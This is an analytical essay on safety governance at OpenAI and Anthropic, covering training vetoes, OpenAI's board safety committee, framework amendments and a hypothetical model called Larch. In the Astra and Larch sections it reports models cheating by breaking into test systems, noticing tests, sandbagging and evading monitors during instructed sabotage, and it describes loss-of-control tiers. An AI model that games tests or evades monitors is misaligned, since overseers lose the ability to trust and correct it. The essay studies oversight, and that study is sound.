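By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was running frontier training without live internet access. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether the individual vetoes are in place, because there may be little to see until an executive uses one. In September, the vetoes were among the recommendations OpenAI was still putting into practice.

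On 18 November, OpenAI also set out a path from research to release. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to internal use by staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI focuses on containing the model. Before and during internal use, the focus shifts to testing the model's alignment and monitoring its behaviour. For public release, OpenAI adds protections against large-scale misuse and misalignment.

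For misalignment, the review before staff use a model matters most, and the protection it gives depends on which rules apply. Leadership can override the result if the SAG conducts the review under Appendix B, but the head of safety could block the model alone if the review follows the September guidelines.

OpenAI is also better able to enforce a veto than it was in the summer. A veto is of little use unless staff can quickly find and turn off the right machines. A central system can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. In August, the company was still building tools to find and halt tests of a particular kind across all its computers.

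### Advice or a veto

*On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version of the framework, proposed that four groups should all have to approve a risky deployment or continued development past a checkpoint. Each group would also have a "big red button" for emergencies. The commentary cited the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had advised against launching but had no veto, and the managers who made the decision were under political pressure.

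An advisory group has some advantages. The CEO can weigh its advice against everything else the company knows, and everyone can see who is responsible for the decision. Its members can also be frank because they know that one overcautious recommendation won't shut down the company's main project. But the arrangement works well only if the CEO wants to hear bad news, and the CEO usually has more reason than anyone to launch.

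When several people hold vetoes, any one of them can block a model, so the most worried person decides. Suppose three executives each have an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw in a safety case. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one of them spots it is seven in eight. The real chance would be lower, because they read the same documents and work for the same company, but still better than one executive's even chance.

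However, some veto-holders are more likely to refuse than others. Research leaders want the run to succeed, and the chief scientist's reputation depends partly on the company's research results. The head of safety is the most likely to refuse, but Axios reported in August that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had recently left. Someone new to the job would find it hard to use their first veto against the chief scientist.

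凤凰网 also reports that the leaders in charge of a training run, such as the research head or vice president, should be accountable for its safety case, and that this should count in their performance reviews. That gives them a good reason to take the case seriously. But the research head or vice president is also one of the case's reviewers. If the same person fills both roles, someone who is partly judging their own work holds one of the vetoes.

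It is also unclear whether a veto is final. The CEO is not among the reviewers that 卜 names. Altman could accept the veto, ask the executive to reconsider, appoint a different executive, or argue that Appendix B gives him the last word. The appendix was written for a different procedure, so that argument would be weak for a training run and stronger for a release. OpenAI could settle this by publishing a rule that nobody can reverse a training veto unless the board's safety committee agrees.

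I expect the vetoes to stop dangerous runs more often than the SAG's advice does, if OpenAI applies them as written. They come earlier, and an executive who uses one does not have to persuade the CEO first. The SAG would still be useful because it can consider a model's risks across many uses and ask for more tests, while an executive reviewing one training run may see only some of those risks.

### Who picks the reviewers, and what they know

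The CEO has a lot of influence over both kinds of reviewer. A SAG member who causes trouble may not be reappointed. The executives with vetoes presumably don't have fixed terms, and most will owe their jobs to Altman or to someone who reports to him.

They also have reasons to want models released. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was preparing for an expected public share sale. Any reviewer who owns equity would gain from a successful launch shortly before the sale and might lose from a long delay. As at Anthropic, the professional stakes could matter as much as the financial ones.

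The SAG's main strength is its access to evidence. It has the staff's reports and any deep dives, and it may ask independent experts for an opinion. The executives who review training runs are even closer to the work and would also have the dissenting report. But neither arrangement helps if a team lower down doesn't pass the evidence up, as happened when staff noticed the message board in May.

A refusal by the SAG is not binding, but a training veto should be once OpenAI has fully adopted the guidelines. On paper, the company therefore gives one executive more power to stop a training run than it gives the whole committee to stop a release.

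### Larch at OpenAI

OpenAI staff have rated the hypothetical model Larch "Critical" for AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level, which it had not done when it published the framework. So OpenAI should stop Larch's reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic and Google could let it continue. The halt might be short, since OpenAI paused work on Astra for two weeks and then let some of it resume under tighter security.

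To restart the training, Larch's team writes a safety case. The reviewer who disagrees with the "low" rating writes in the dissenting report that Larch sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested, and that an earlier model wrote some of the tests. The team replies that Larch also behaved well in the transcripts where it did not mention being tested. The research vice president and the chief scientist accept this answer, but the head of safety does not and vetoes the run on Friday afternoon.

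The research teams still want thousands of copies of Larch by Monday. They could argue that the veto covers only further training, not use of the finished version. Larch would then need the review that comes before internal deployment. If that review goes to the SAG, the group could ask for better monitoring first or recommend against deployment, though Altman could overrule it the same day.

The product team's argument about the competitor would have to meet a fairly strict test. OpenAI can lower its safeguards because of another developer's model only if it can rigorously confirm that the developer has produced a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so news of a launch that may happen soon is not enough. OpenAI would also have to announce the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

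It would be easier to lower Larch's rating. If the SAG agreed that Larch was only "High", because it still needed people to choose research directions, the halt on development would no longer apply. The safeguard listed specifically for self-improvement would then be strong security, and the rest of the decision would depend on whether the general safeguards seemed sufficient.

Altman could also decide over the weekend without involving the SAG, since Appendix B allows it. If an employee saw the copies running on Monday and asked for a summary of the SAG's recommendation, they would learn that it had not made one.

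## OpenAI: the board's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI nonprofit's board can stop the release of a dangerous model even if the chief executive, Sam Altman, has approved it against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Altman does not sit on the SSC. Its chair has testified that it twice formally asked for a delay, and no such request is publicly known from Anthropic's Trust or Google's councils. But some of the documents that define the SSC's powers are secret, and its members serve part-time.

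### How Altman left the committee

OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, led by four directors: Altman; Bret Taylor, the chair of the board; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Earlier that month, the safety researcher Jan Leike had resigned, complaining that OpenAI neglected safety in favour of "shiny products". Fortune (2024) pointed out that Altman's place on the committee might attract scrutiny after such criticism, since he would be helping to oversee the company he ran.

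Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined while Altman was still a member, according to OpenAI. In September 2024, OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major models, and it could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. It was to do this "along with the full board", which included Altman, so it was unclear whether the committee could delay a release alone.

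### The nonprofit and the company it controls

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Since a restructuring in October 2025, this nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI Group, a separate public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. Each has its own board. The Foundation holds special Class N shares that let its board appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors.

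OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California both reviewed the plan, because state governments supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general also represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. Both attorneys general allowed the restructuring after OpenAI made a series of commitments, several of them about the SSC.

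### What the committee can do

OpenAI's commitments to Delaware overlap heavily with those in its memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). Together they give the committee three main powers:

- It oversees and reviews safety and security practices throughout OpenAI, for both the development and the deployment of models.
- It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems".
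- It has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the nonprofit and the company.

The committee can halt a release even if the model meets every threshold in OpenAI's framework. Executives therefore can't overcome the committee's objection by showing that they followed the framework, or by loosening it first. Anthropic's Trust has no veto this broad.

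The company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. The memorandum applies the same rule to the SSC's decisions. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, must balance stockholders' interests against the public benefit.

Under this duty, directors cannot argue against a delay on the grounds that it would cost OpenAI money. They could still argue that a delay would keep a useful medical tool from patients or let a less careful competitor take the lead, since both arguments are about benefiting humanity. Directors who were really worried about revenue could make the same arguments, and their motive would be very hard to prove.

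### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics of the restructuring, argues that outsiders therefore don't know what the committee can approve or reject in practice. The contract behind the approval right and the nonprofit board's September 2024 written decision setting out the committee's authority are not public.

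The missing definition matters because many early signs of misalignment look like ordinary engineering problems. If a model cheats on its programming tests, an engineer might see a bug in the tests, while a safety researcher might see a model learning to deceive. A product team that called the cheating a quality problem might never bring it to the committee.

Kolter interprets the committee's remit broadly. In an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025), he said it was concerned with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not just threats to human existence. The issues could range from weapons to chatbots that damage users' mental health. Under this interpretation, the committee could take up almost any question about misalignment, but its members would have to divide their time between a new model's safety case and many other subjects.

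### Approval or review?

Public descriptions of the committee's role in a release differ. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and the SSC oversees it. The agreements with the states use the stronger word "approval". According to a TechCrunch article, republished by Ammon News as *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), the committee has "the final say" on new models. Kolter has mentioned a "final review".

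Leadership probably makes the decision, and the committee then reviews major models and can stop them. It is still unclear whether the company needs the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects. If approval isn't required, executives could avoid the committee by not asking it, and a model could be released because the committee's five members hadn't found time to read the evidence.

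The memorandum does not settle this, because it makes the approval right "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring without describing that practice.

There is even less public evidence about safety cases for training runs. The committee oversees model development, so it should be able to request them. But OpenAI described the committee's power to halt as a power over releases. To stop a training run, the committee would probably have to use its approval right and argue that starting or continuing the run was a safety decision. According to 凤凰网's summary, the September 2026 guidelines give the vetoes to senior managers. No public document shows that the committee must approve a training safety case.

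The committee may not automatically receive a training safety case. Kolter can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety. If the executives don't share a training safety case outside their own group, he would have to know about it and ask for it to see it.

### Two formal delays

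The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Not For Private Gain quotes from the transcript of 12 May 2026, in which Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He added that the committee had often asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also caused delays, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

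When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The two formal delays are limited evidence that it has. The public doesn't know which models they affected, how long they lasted, or whether the concern was misalignment, misuse or something else. Kolter also had a reason to present the committee as effective, because he was testifying in a case about whether OpenAI had stayed true to its mission.

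The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they didn't mind much. Outsiders could judge this more easily if OpenAI published how long each delay lasted and what changed as a result. The committee's informal requests may matter more than its formal ones, because a team that expects Kolter to ask for more data has a reason to collect it before he does.

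### Clearing Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyberattacks. If the SSC has the final say on releases, it must have cleared this one, or at least chosen not to stop it. TechCrunch does not describe a vote. Two days before the launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient. Neither that announcement nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which came out with the model, mentions the committee.

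The evidence on misalignment was hard to judge. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left open a tempting way to cheat by breaking into the systems around the test. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

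But OpenAI also found that Astra was better at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning, and less likely to write anything there that would expose it. Astra could avoid detection when testers told it to do badly on purpose, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors when they told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

Anyone deciding whether to release Astra had to consider these results together, because the low rate of bad behaviour could mean that Astra is better aligned or that it has become better at noticing tests without saying so. OpenAI responds that Astra evaded monitors mostly when testers told it to, and that its reasoning showed no sign of hidden messages. This is a reasonable argument for releasing Astra, but it is less reassuring about later models, because OpenAI said it took the trend seriously.

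Korbak and two colleagues asked for a stricter rule in their October letter to the SSC and other oversight bodies. They argued that as long as companies depend for safety on monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing from its reasoning), they should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. One of the three had worked on finding the cause of the drop in Astra's monitorability. It is not publicly known whether the committee considered such a rule for Astra.

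The committee also had no detailed published standard to apply, because OpenAI's framework still did not specify safeguards for "Critical" models when Astra arrived. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising safeguards when it needed them. The safeguards may still have been good, but the people who designed them largely decided what would count as sufficient protection.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that, besides delaying Astra, OpenAI decided later in September not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Both decisions delayed important products, but they can't be counted as refusals by the committee without evidence that it asked for them.

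### Who sits on the committee

All four members named in September 2024 were still directors of the Foundation two years later. If none has left the committee, Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 brought it to five members.

| Member | Background | Role on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Professor of machine learning | Observer |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher | Non-voting observer |
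| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, formerly at Sony | Director |

Three of the five therefore also help to run the company they oversee. That is a better proportion than on the full Foundation board, where nine of the 11 directors, including Altman, sit on both boards. A director with two seats might discuss how OpenAI could grow faster in one meeting and decide whether to hold back its best model in the next. The mission-only duty should apply to safety decisions in both meetings, and directors with two seats have to take annual training on their duties, but they will still remember the commercial discussions when they make safety decisions.

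OpenAI defends the arrangement by pointing to the Foundation's control of the company. The OpenAI Foundation says the SSC "provides governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI" and credits the two attorneys general with strengthening the framework. One practical advantage of sharing directors is that they learn about the company's plans early.

Some directors also do business with OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors who were on the Foundation's board before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers.

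Of the six, only D'Angelo is on the SSC. Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer and would presumably suffer if a useful new model came out late. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI published about a year after the agreements, adds that D'Angelo owns equity in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. This doesn't prove that he has voted for his own interests, or even that they were at stake in any vote. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing its conflict-of-interest policy and listing the decisions from which directors have withdrawn.

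The nonprofit also gains from successful launches. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (December 2026) quoted a New York Times report on the Foundation's assets, most of which are presumably its shares in the company. If OpenAI's value fell, the Foundation would have less for medical research and its other grants. A director who ignored stockholders might still worry about that, since the grants are part of the mission.

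### Why Christiano joined

Christiano, who has spent his career on alignment, was appointed to the committee on 9 September, six days after Astra's release. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Taken literally, these figures mean he expects the risk to rise to about 6% in each of the second and third years, but he warned that his estimates were neither precise nor stable.

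He argues that AI could soon automate AI research, and that the resulting systems could improve too fast for people to correct mistakes. He also argues that companies train their agents to get as much reward as possible, which could give the agents a reason to seek power and hide what they've done. He thinks recent incidents show that the danger is more than theoretical.

He wrote that he was joining because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion, and that his decision was "not an endorsement or criticism" of its safety practices. He also asked the public to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee does not yet meet that standard, because outsiders cannot see how it decides.

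His views could make individual votes difficult. He thinks an acceptable level of risk would require coordination within and between countries, which one company can't provide. If he voted against every model until that happened, he would probably lose the other members' support quickly. If he instead judges each release by whether it raises or lowers the overall danger, he may approve models even though he considers the industry's risks unacceptable. He has not said publicly which test he will use.

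Christiano also remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests advanced models. The Foundation said he would recuse himself there from all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. This reduces the conflict of interest on the government's side, but also keeps one of CAISI's best-qualified people away from its tests. TechCrunch doubted that the recusal would calm worries about the AI industry's influence on policy. The Foundation did not say in its announcement whether he still owns equity from his earlier years at OpenAI.

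The *OpenAI Report Card* website suggests, based on the timing, that appointing Christiano was a public relations move. OpenAI had promised that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed him about six weeks before that deadline, during the uproar over the Hugging Face breach. Public relations may have been the motive, but companies looking for good publicity don't usually appoint someone who announces that they are not on track. The reason for his appointment also doesn't affect his ability to read a safety case.

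### Part-time members without staff

Kolter and Christiano can judge technical evidence for themselves, which most of the trustees and directors at Anthropic would struggle to do. But the committee's members are part-time and have to find the time to do so. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for its grants and general operations, and in early September it still had no chief executive.

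The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends on evidence that OpenAI's employees choose and summarise. Even one researcher working for Kolter could read the raw transcripts behind a reassuring average, or check whether a promised monitor was running. Such checks would have been useful before the Hugging Face breach. The coalition could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier security failures, and in September TechCrunch reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents.

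The memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit reasonable access to staff, models and research for free. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The board therefore has good grounds to demand a small technical team for the SSC, and if the committee still lacks one, that is partly the board's choice.

Taylor, who chairs both boards, seems to think of the nonprofit differently. When a lawyer asked him at the trial whether it had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he answered that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". His answer is partly fair, since the nonprofit does not need its own laboratory. But the committee is supposed to check whether the company ensures safety, and it needs people who can do that.

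### The mission report and the share listing

OpenAI promised both states that it would report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had not published the first report by early September 2026, but the restructuring's first anniversary was not until late October. The Not For Private Gain coalition asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the SSC had delayed models, how the committee learned of safety incidents, what resources it had, and what "safety and security" means. In its own review of OpenAI's promises, the coalition rated the company compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, because of Kolter's testimony, but "potentially noncompliant" on giving the nonprofit enough staff and on putting the mission first in safety decisions.

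OpenAI may list its shares in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself take away the committee's rights, which come from the nonprofit's control of the company, the contract and the company's charter, not from ownership of the ordinary shares. With certain exceptions, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval before it creates new shares that carry votes for directors. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken its Class N shares. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that the contract will survive the listing.

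Even if every right survives, they will all become harder to use. As at Anthropic, holding back a major model could lower the share price, and directors who sit on both boards would hear from angry investors. The mission-only duty might then become more useful because it gives directors a legal answer to shareholders who complain that they ignored the price.

### Who could reverse a "no"

Altman has no published power to overrule the committee. The Foundation's board, on which he has one of 11 votes, has more influence over it, since a board can normally choose the members of its own committees. The board would have to warn California before reducing the committee's authority, but replacing a stubborn member might not count as a change of authority.

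The chair is harder to replace because they can't be a director of the company. Only Kolter and Christiano currently meet that condition. To install a friendlier chair, the board would have to recruit a new director or persuade an existing one to leave the company's board, and outsiders would probably notice.

If OpenAI ignored a refusal, California could take it to court in San Francisco. In its earlier review, Not For Private Gain quoted Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, promising to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. Kathy Jennings, his counterpart in Delaware, said her office was willing to go to court. Both attorneys general would first have to find out about the dispute. OpenAI has agreed to meet regularly with Bonta's office, but the memorandum requires only senior company staff and members of a different board committee, Mission & Strategy, to make themselves available. Kolter could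 presumably call Bonta, but the memorandum doesn't require him to.

### Larch reaches the committee

Suppose Altman lets thousands of copies of Larch, the hypothetical model, start work on Monday without asking the SAG, and an employee tells Kolter on Tuesday. OpenAI has not released Larch to the public, so the committee's clearest power does not obviously apply. Kolter could argue that this is internal deployment of a "Critical" model and therefore a safety decision that the committee can reject. The company's lawyers could reply that running experiments is ordinary research. The answer is in a contract that the public can't read, and the copies may keep working while the two sides argue.

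Christiano reads the safety case that evening. He asks for the transcripts in which Larch wrote that it was probably being tested. He also asks for a list of everything the earlier model contributed, because that model wrote some of Larch's tests. OpenAI may have such a list, because its September guidelines, according to 凤凰网, recommend making it easy to trace where a misaligned model has produced training data or graded other models.

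The committee's position is much stronger two months later, when the product team wants to release Larch, because the committee can refuse even if the SAG and Altman both approve. The product team knows that it can't mention lost revenue, so it argues that the competitor is careless and that humanity would be better off with Larch in the lead. Kolter and Christiano are not convinced. If the committee decides by majority, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman can outvote them, and all three also sit on the company's board.

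## Who can change the rules a safety case is judged by

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each judge safety cases against their own framework, which they can rewrite. If a company loosens its framework, a case that would have failed last month can pass this month without anyone overruling a reviewer. If a model reaches a level the company has no standard for yet, the people deciding on the model also decide what standard it has to meet. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has some protection against both problems because it can halt a release even if the model meets every published threshold, while the other approvers depend more on the framework's text.

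None of the three companies has published a rule against changing its framework while a decision on a model is pending. They differ in who must approve a change and who is only told about it.

| Framework | Who proposes a change | Who approves it | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust gives its views |
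| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The Safety Advisory Group can recommend one | Presumably the CEO | The SSC has oversight |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The Safety Advisory Group or any of several executives | Not named; the legal team runs the process | The SSC and the board of OpenAI Ireland see material changes |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Not public | Not public | Not public |

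### How Anthropic amends its policy

Under Anthropic's current policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trustees can object to an amendment but can't vote it down, although they elect most of the board. Anthropic has to publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record what changed. It doesn't have to give advance notice, so it could judge a model by a new threshold on the same day it publishes that threshold.

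The people who propose amendments also approve Risk Reports. If they find that a case falls short, they can propose a lower standard, but a majority of the directors must approve it.

At least twice, Anthropic has changed its rules shortly before applying them. On 14 May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its "ASL-3" security standard had to protect against. Later that month, it put the ASL-3 safeguards into force for the first time. Anthropic explained that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people having access to a model without safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to that danger. For misalignment, it was worried about a model sabotaging the company from the inside, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal the model. These reasons are decent, but they would have been easier to trust if Anthropic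 had given them a year earlier.

The second change came on 8 July 2026, when Anthropic amended its threshold for automated AI research, a week before the assessment date for the models in its August Risk Report. One way to meet this threshold is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two normal years. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which gives a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

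The July amendment settled a case that this definition had left unclear, in which AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would be without them, but a chip shortage keeps overall progress at its usual pace. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress gives less reason to expect an acceleration.

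This makes sense as a definition, but it also means that AI could be doing most of a company's research without the company meeting this part of the threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but still thought they might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold. Zinner reported that Anthropic decided in November that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. If anyone hoped the amendment would keep the company below the threshold, it worked for only four months. Anthropic had not changed the threshold again by 2 December, when it still listed the July version of the policy as current.

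Mowshowitz observed that Anthropic's threshold definitions had gone from simple statements to more specific ones. Specific wording is harder to reinterpret later, but by July the people choosing the details knew a lot about the models they were about to assess.

Some of Anthropic's standards are outside the policy, in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Roadmap is a list of public goals, such as keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for concerning behaviour. These goals make up much of what Anthropic plans to do at the automated research threshold. Anthropic has to share the Roadmap with the board and the Trust, but the policy does not require their approval for changes. Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments" and promises to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. The public can follow changes in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety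 Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of goals completed or "meaningfully modified".

### The promise to pause

Anthropic made its largest amendment to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, when version 3.0 replaced the earlier commitments to pause. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the original 2023 policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

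The promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew. In the first version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. In the second version, Anthropic might loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, Anthropic would also put significant effort into asking the US government to regulate. But this was in a footnote, and many people believed that the company had firmly promised to stop.

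Amodei and the board approved version 3.0 unanimously, according to a TIME report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Jared Kaplan, the last person Anthropic had publicly named as its RSO, told TIME that "unilateral commitments" made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The Trust had a right to be consulted, but its consent wasn't required.

Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on all the companies building powerful models. If one careful company stops while the others continue, it says, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

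Anthropic's best example of a rule change is security. Its old policy suggested that it would need protection strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model, which is extremely expensive and might have required a long pause. Version 3.0 of the policy moved this to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if its competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if its competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

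Williams and Freund reacted badly at first because they thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, they thought, whereas admitting to high risk in a report and justifying going ahead would not cause the same alarm. They also worried that other companies would copy Anthropic in dropping the commitment but not in publishing Risk Reports. On reflection they became more positive, partly because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken. If Anthropic had left the promise in its policy and relied on the exception, they wrote, it would have had an incentive to play down how much risk its own models added.

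The collective action argument is strong for security against governments, but weaker for misalignment. Anthropic also dropped its requirement to write an affirmative case on misalignment, which it could have written whatever its competitors did. The requirement would have been a heavy burden only if Anthropic couldn't make the case, since it might then have had to hold the model back. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid this. But it could have dropped any implied duty to stop and still kept the duty to attempt a full case and publish the result. The Risk Reports partly fulfill that duty.

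Nine months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, as Eadicicco reported. Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely even under the old promise, so the pause counts in the company's favour. It doesn't refute the collective action argument, because Anthropic kept developing models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called a general pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but asked for laws that would limit the speed of every leading company. He added that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". This is a promise from the current chief executive that did not require a vote by the directors.

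### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two documents with different procedures. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 makes the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) responsible for overseeing the framework and deciding whether to recommend certain updates. The SAG also influences the standard by approving the threat models, OpenAI's accounts of how each kind of severe harm could happen. But the company's leadership makes all final decisions, so an amendment presumably needs the CEO's agreement. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) might be able to block an amendment through its right to approve safety decisions, if changing the framework counts as one.

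OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the law, has a clearer procedure for updates. The SAG, the general counsel, executive leadership and the heads of safety systems, preparedness, security and compliance can propose them. The legal team runs the process and decides which updates are needed. Staff present material updates to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

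Seeing a change "for oversight" is weaker than approving it, and OpenAI doesn't promise to present it before it takes effect. The 30 days also start when OpenAI updates this framework, so the company could judge a model under the new version and release the model before the public could read the changes. At Anthropic, the public would have the new text by the time it applied, and the directors would have voted on it.

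The part of this framework that deals most directly with misalignment is also the most likely to change. OpenAI sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. A model in the second tier can reliably evade detection, including by people or systems that read its written reasoning. In the third, monitoring can no longer reliably detect whether the model is escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except where they cover self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially. OpenAI is honest about this, but an approver could have trouble refusing a model because of a tier that the company considers provisional.

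### Lowering the standard because a rival did

The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in an area where a rival has produced a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if the change adds little to the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

These conditions are much better than a general right to match competitors, and outsiders should know if OpenAI uses the clause, because it has to acknowledge this publicly. But how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards depends on the rival's. Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards score eight out of ten and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards that score four. OpenAI could drop to five and still be more protective. If another rival then releases a model at two, OpenAI could drop to three. Each time, it would have to judge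 that it was adding little to the overall risk, which gets easier to argue as other models make the world more dangerous.

That argument should usually fail for misalignment, as it would at Google, because a rival's misaligned model doesn't stop OpenAI's own from doing harm. But the clause doesn't exclude misalignment, so someone has to make this point whenever OpenAI considers using the clause for misalignment.

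The clause also doesn't require directors to vote, whereas Anthropic's rule on marginal risk does. But Anthropic's rule doesn't require the company's safeguards to be better than its competitors'.

### Astra and the missing standard

OpenAI's framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards would be enough for a "Critical" model in any of these areas. It wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

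OpenAI's Astra was the first to reach it, in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that the company thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI released Astra in September without having published the rewrite.

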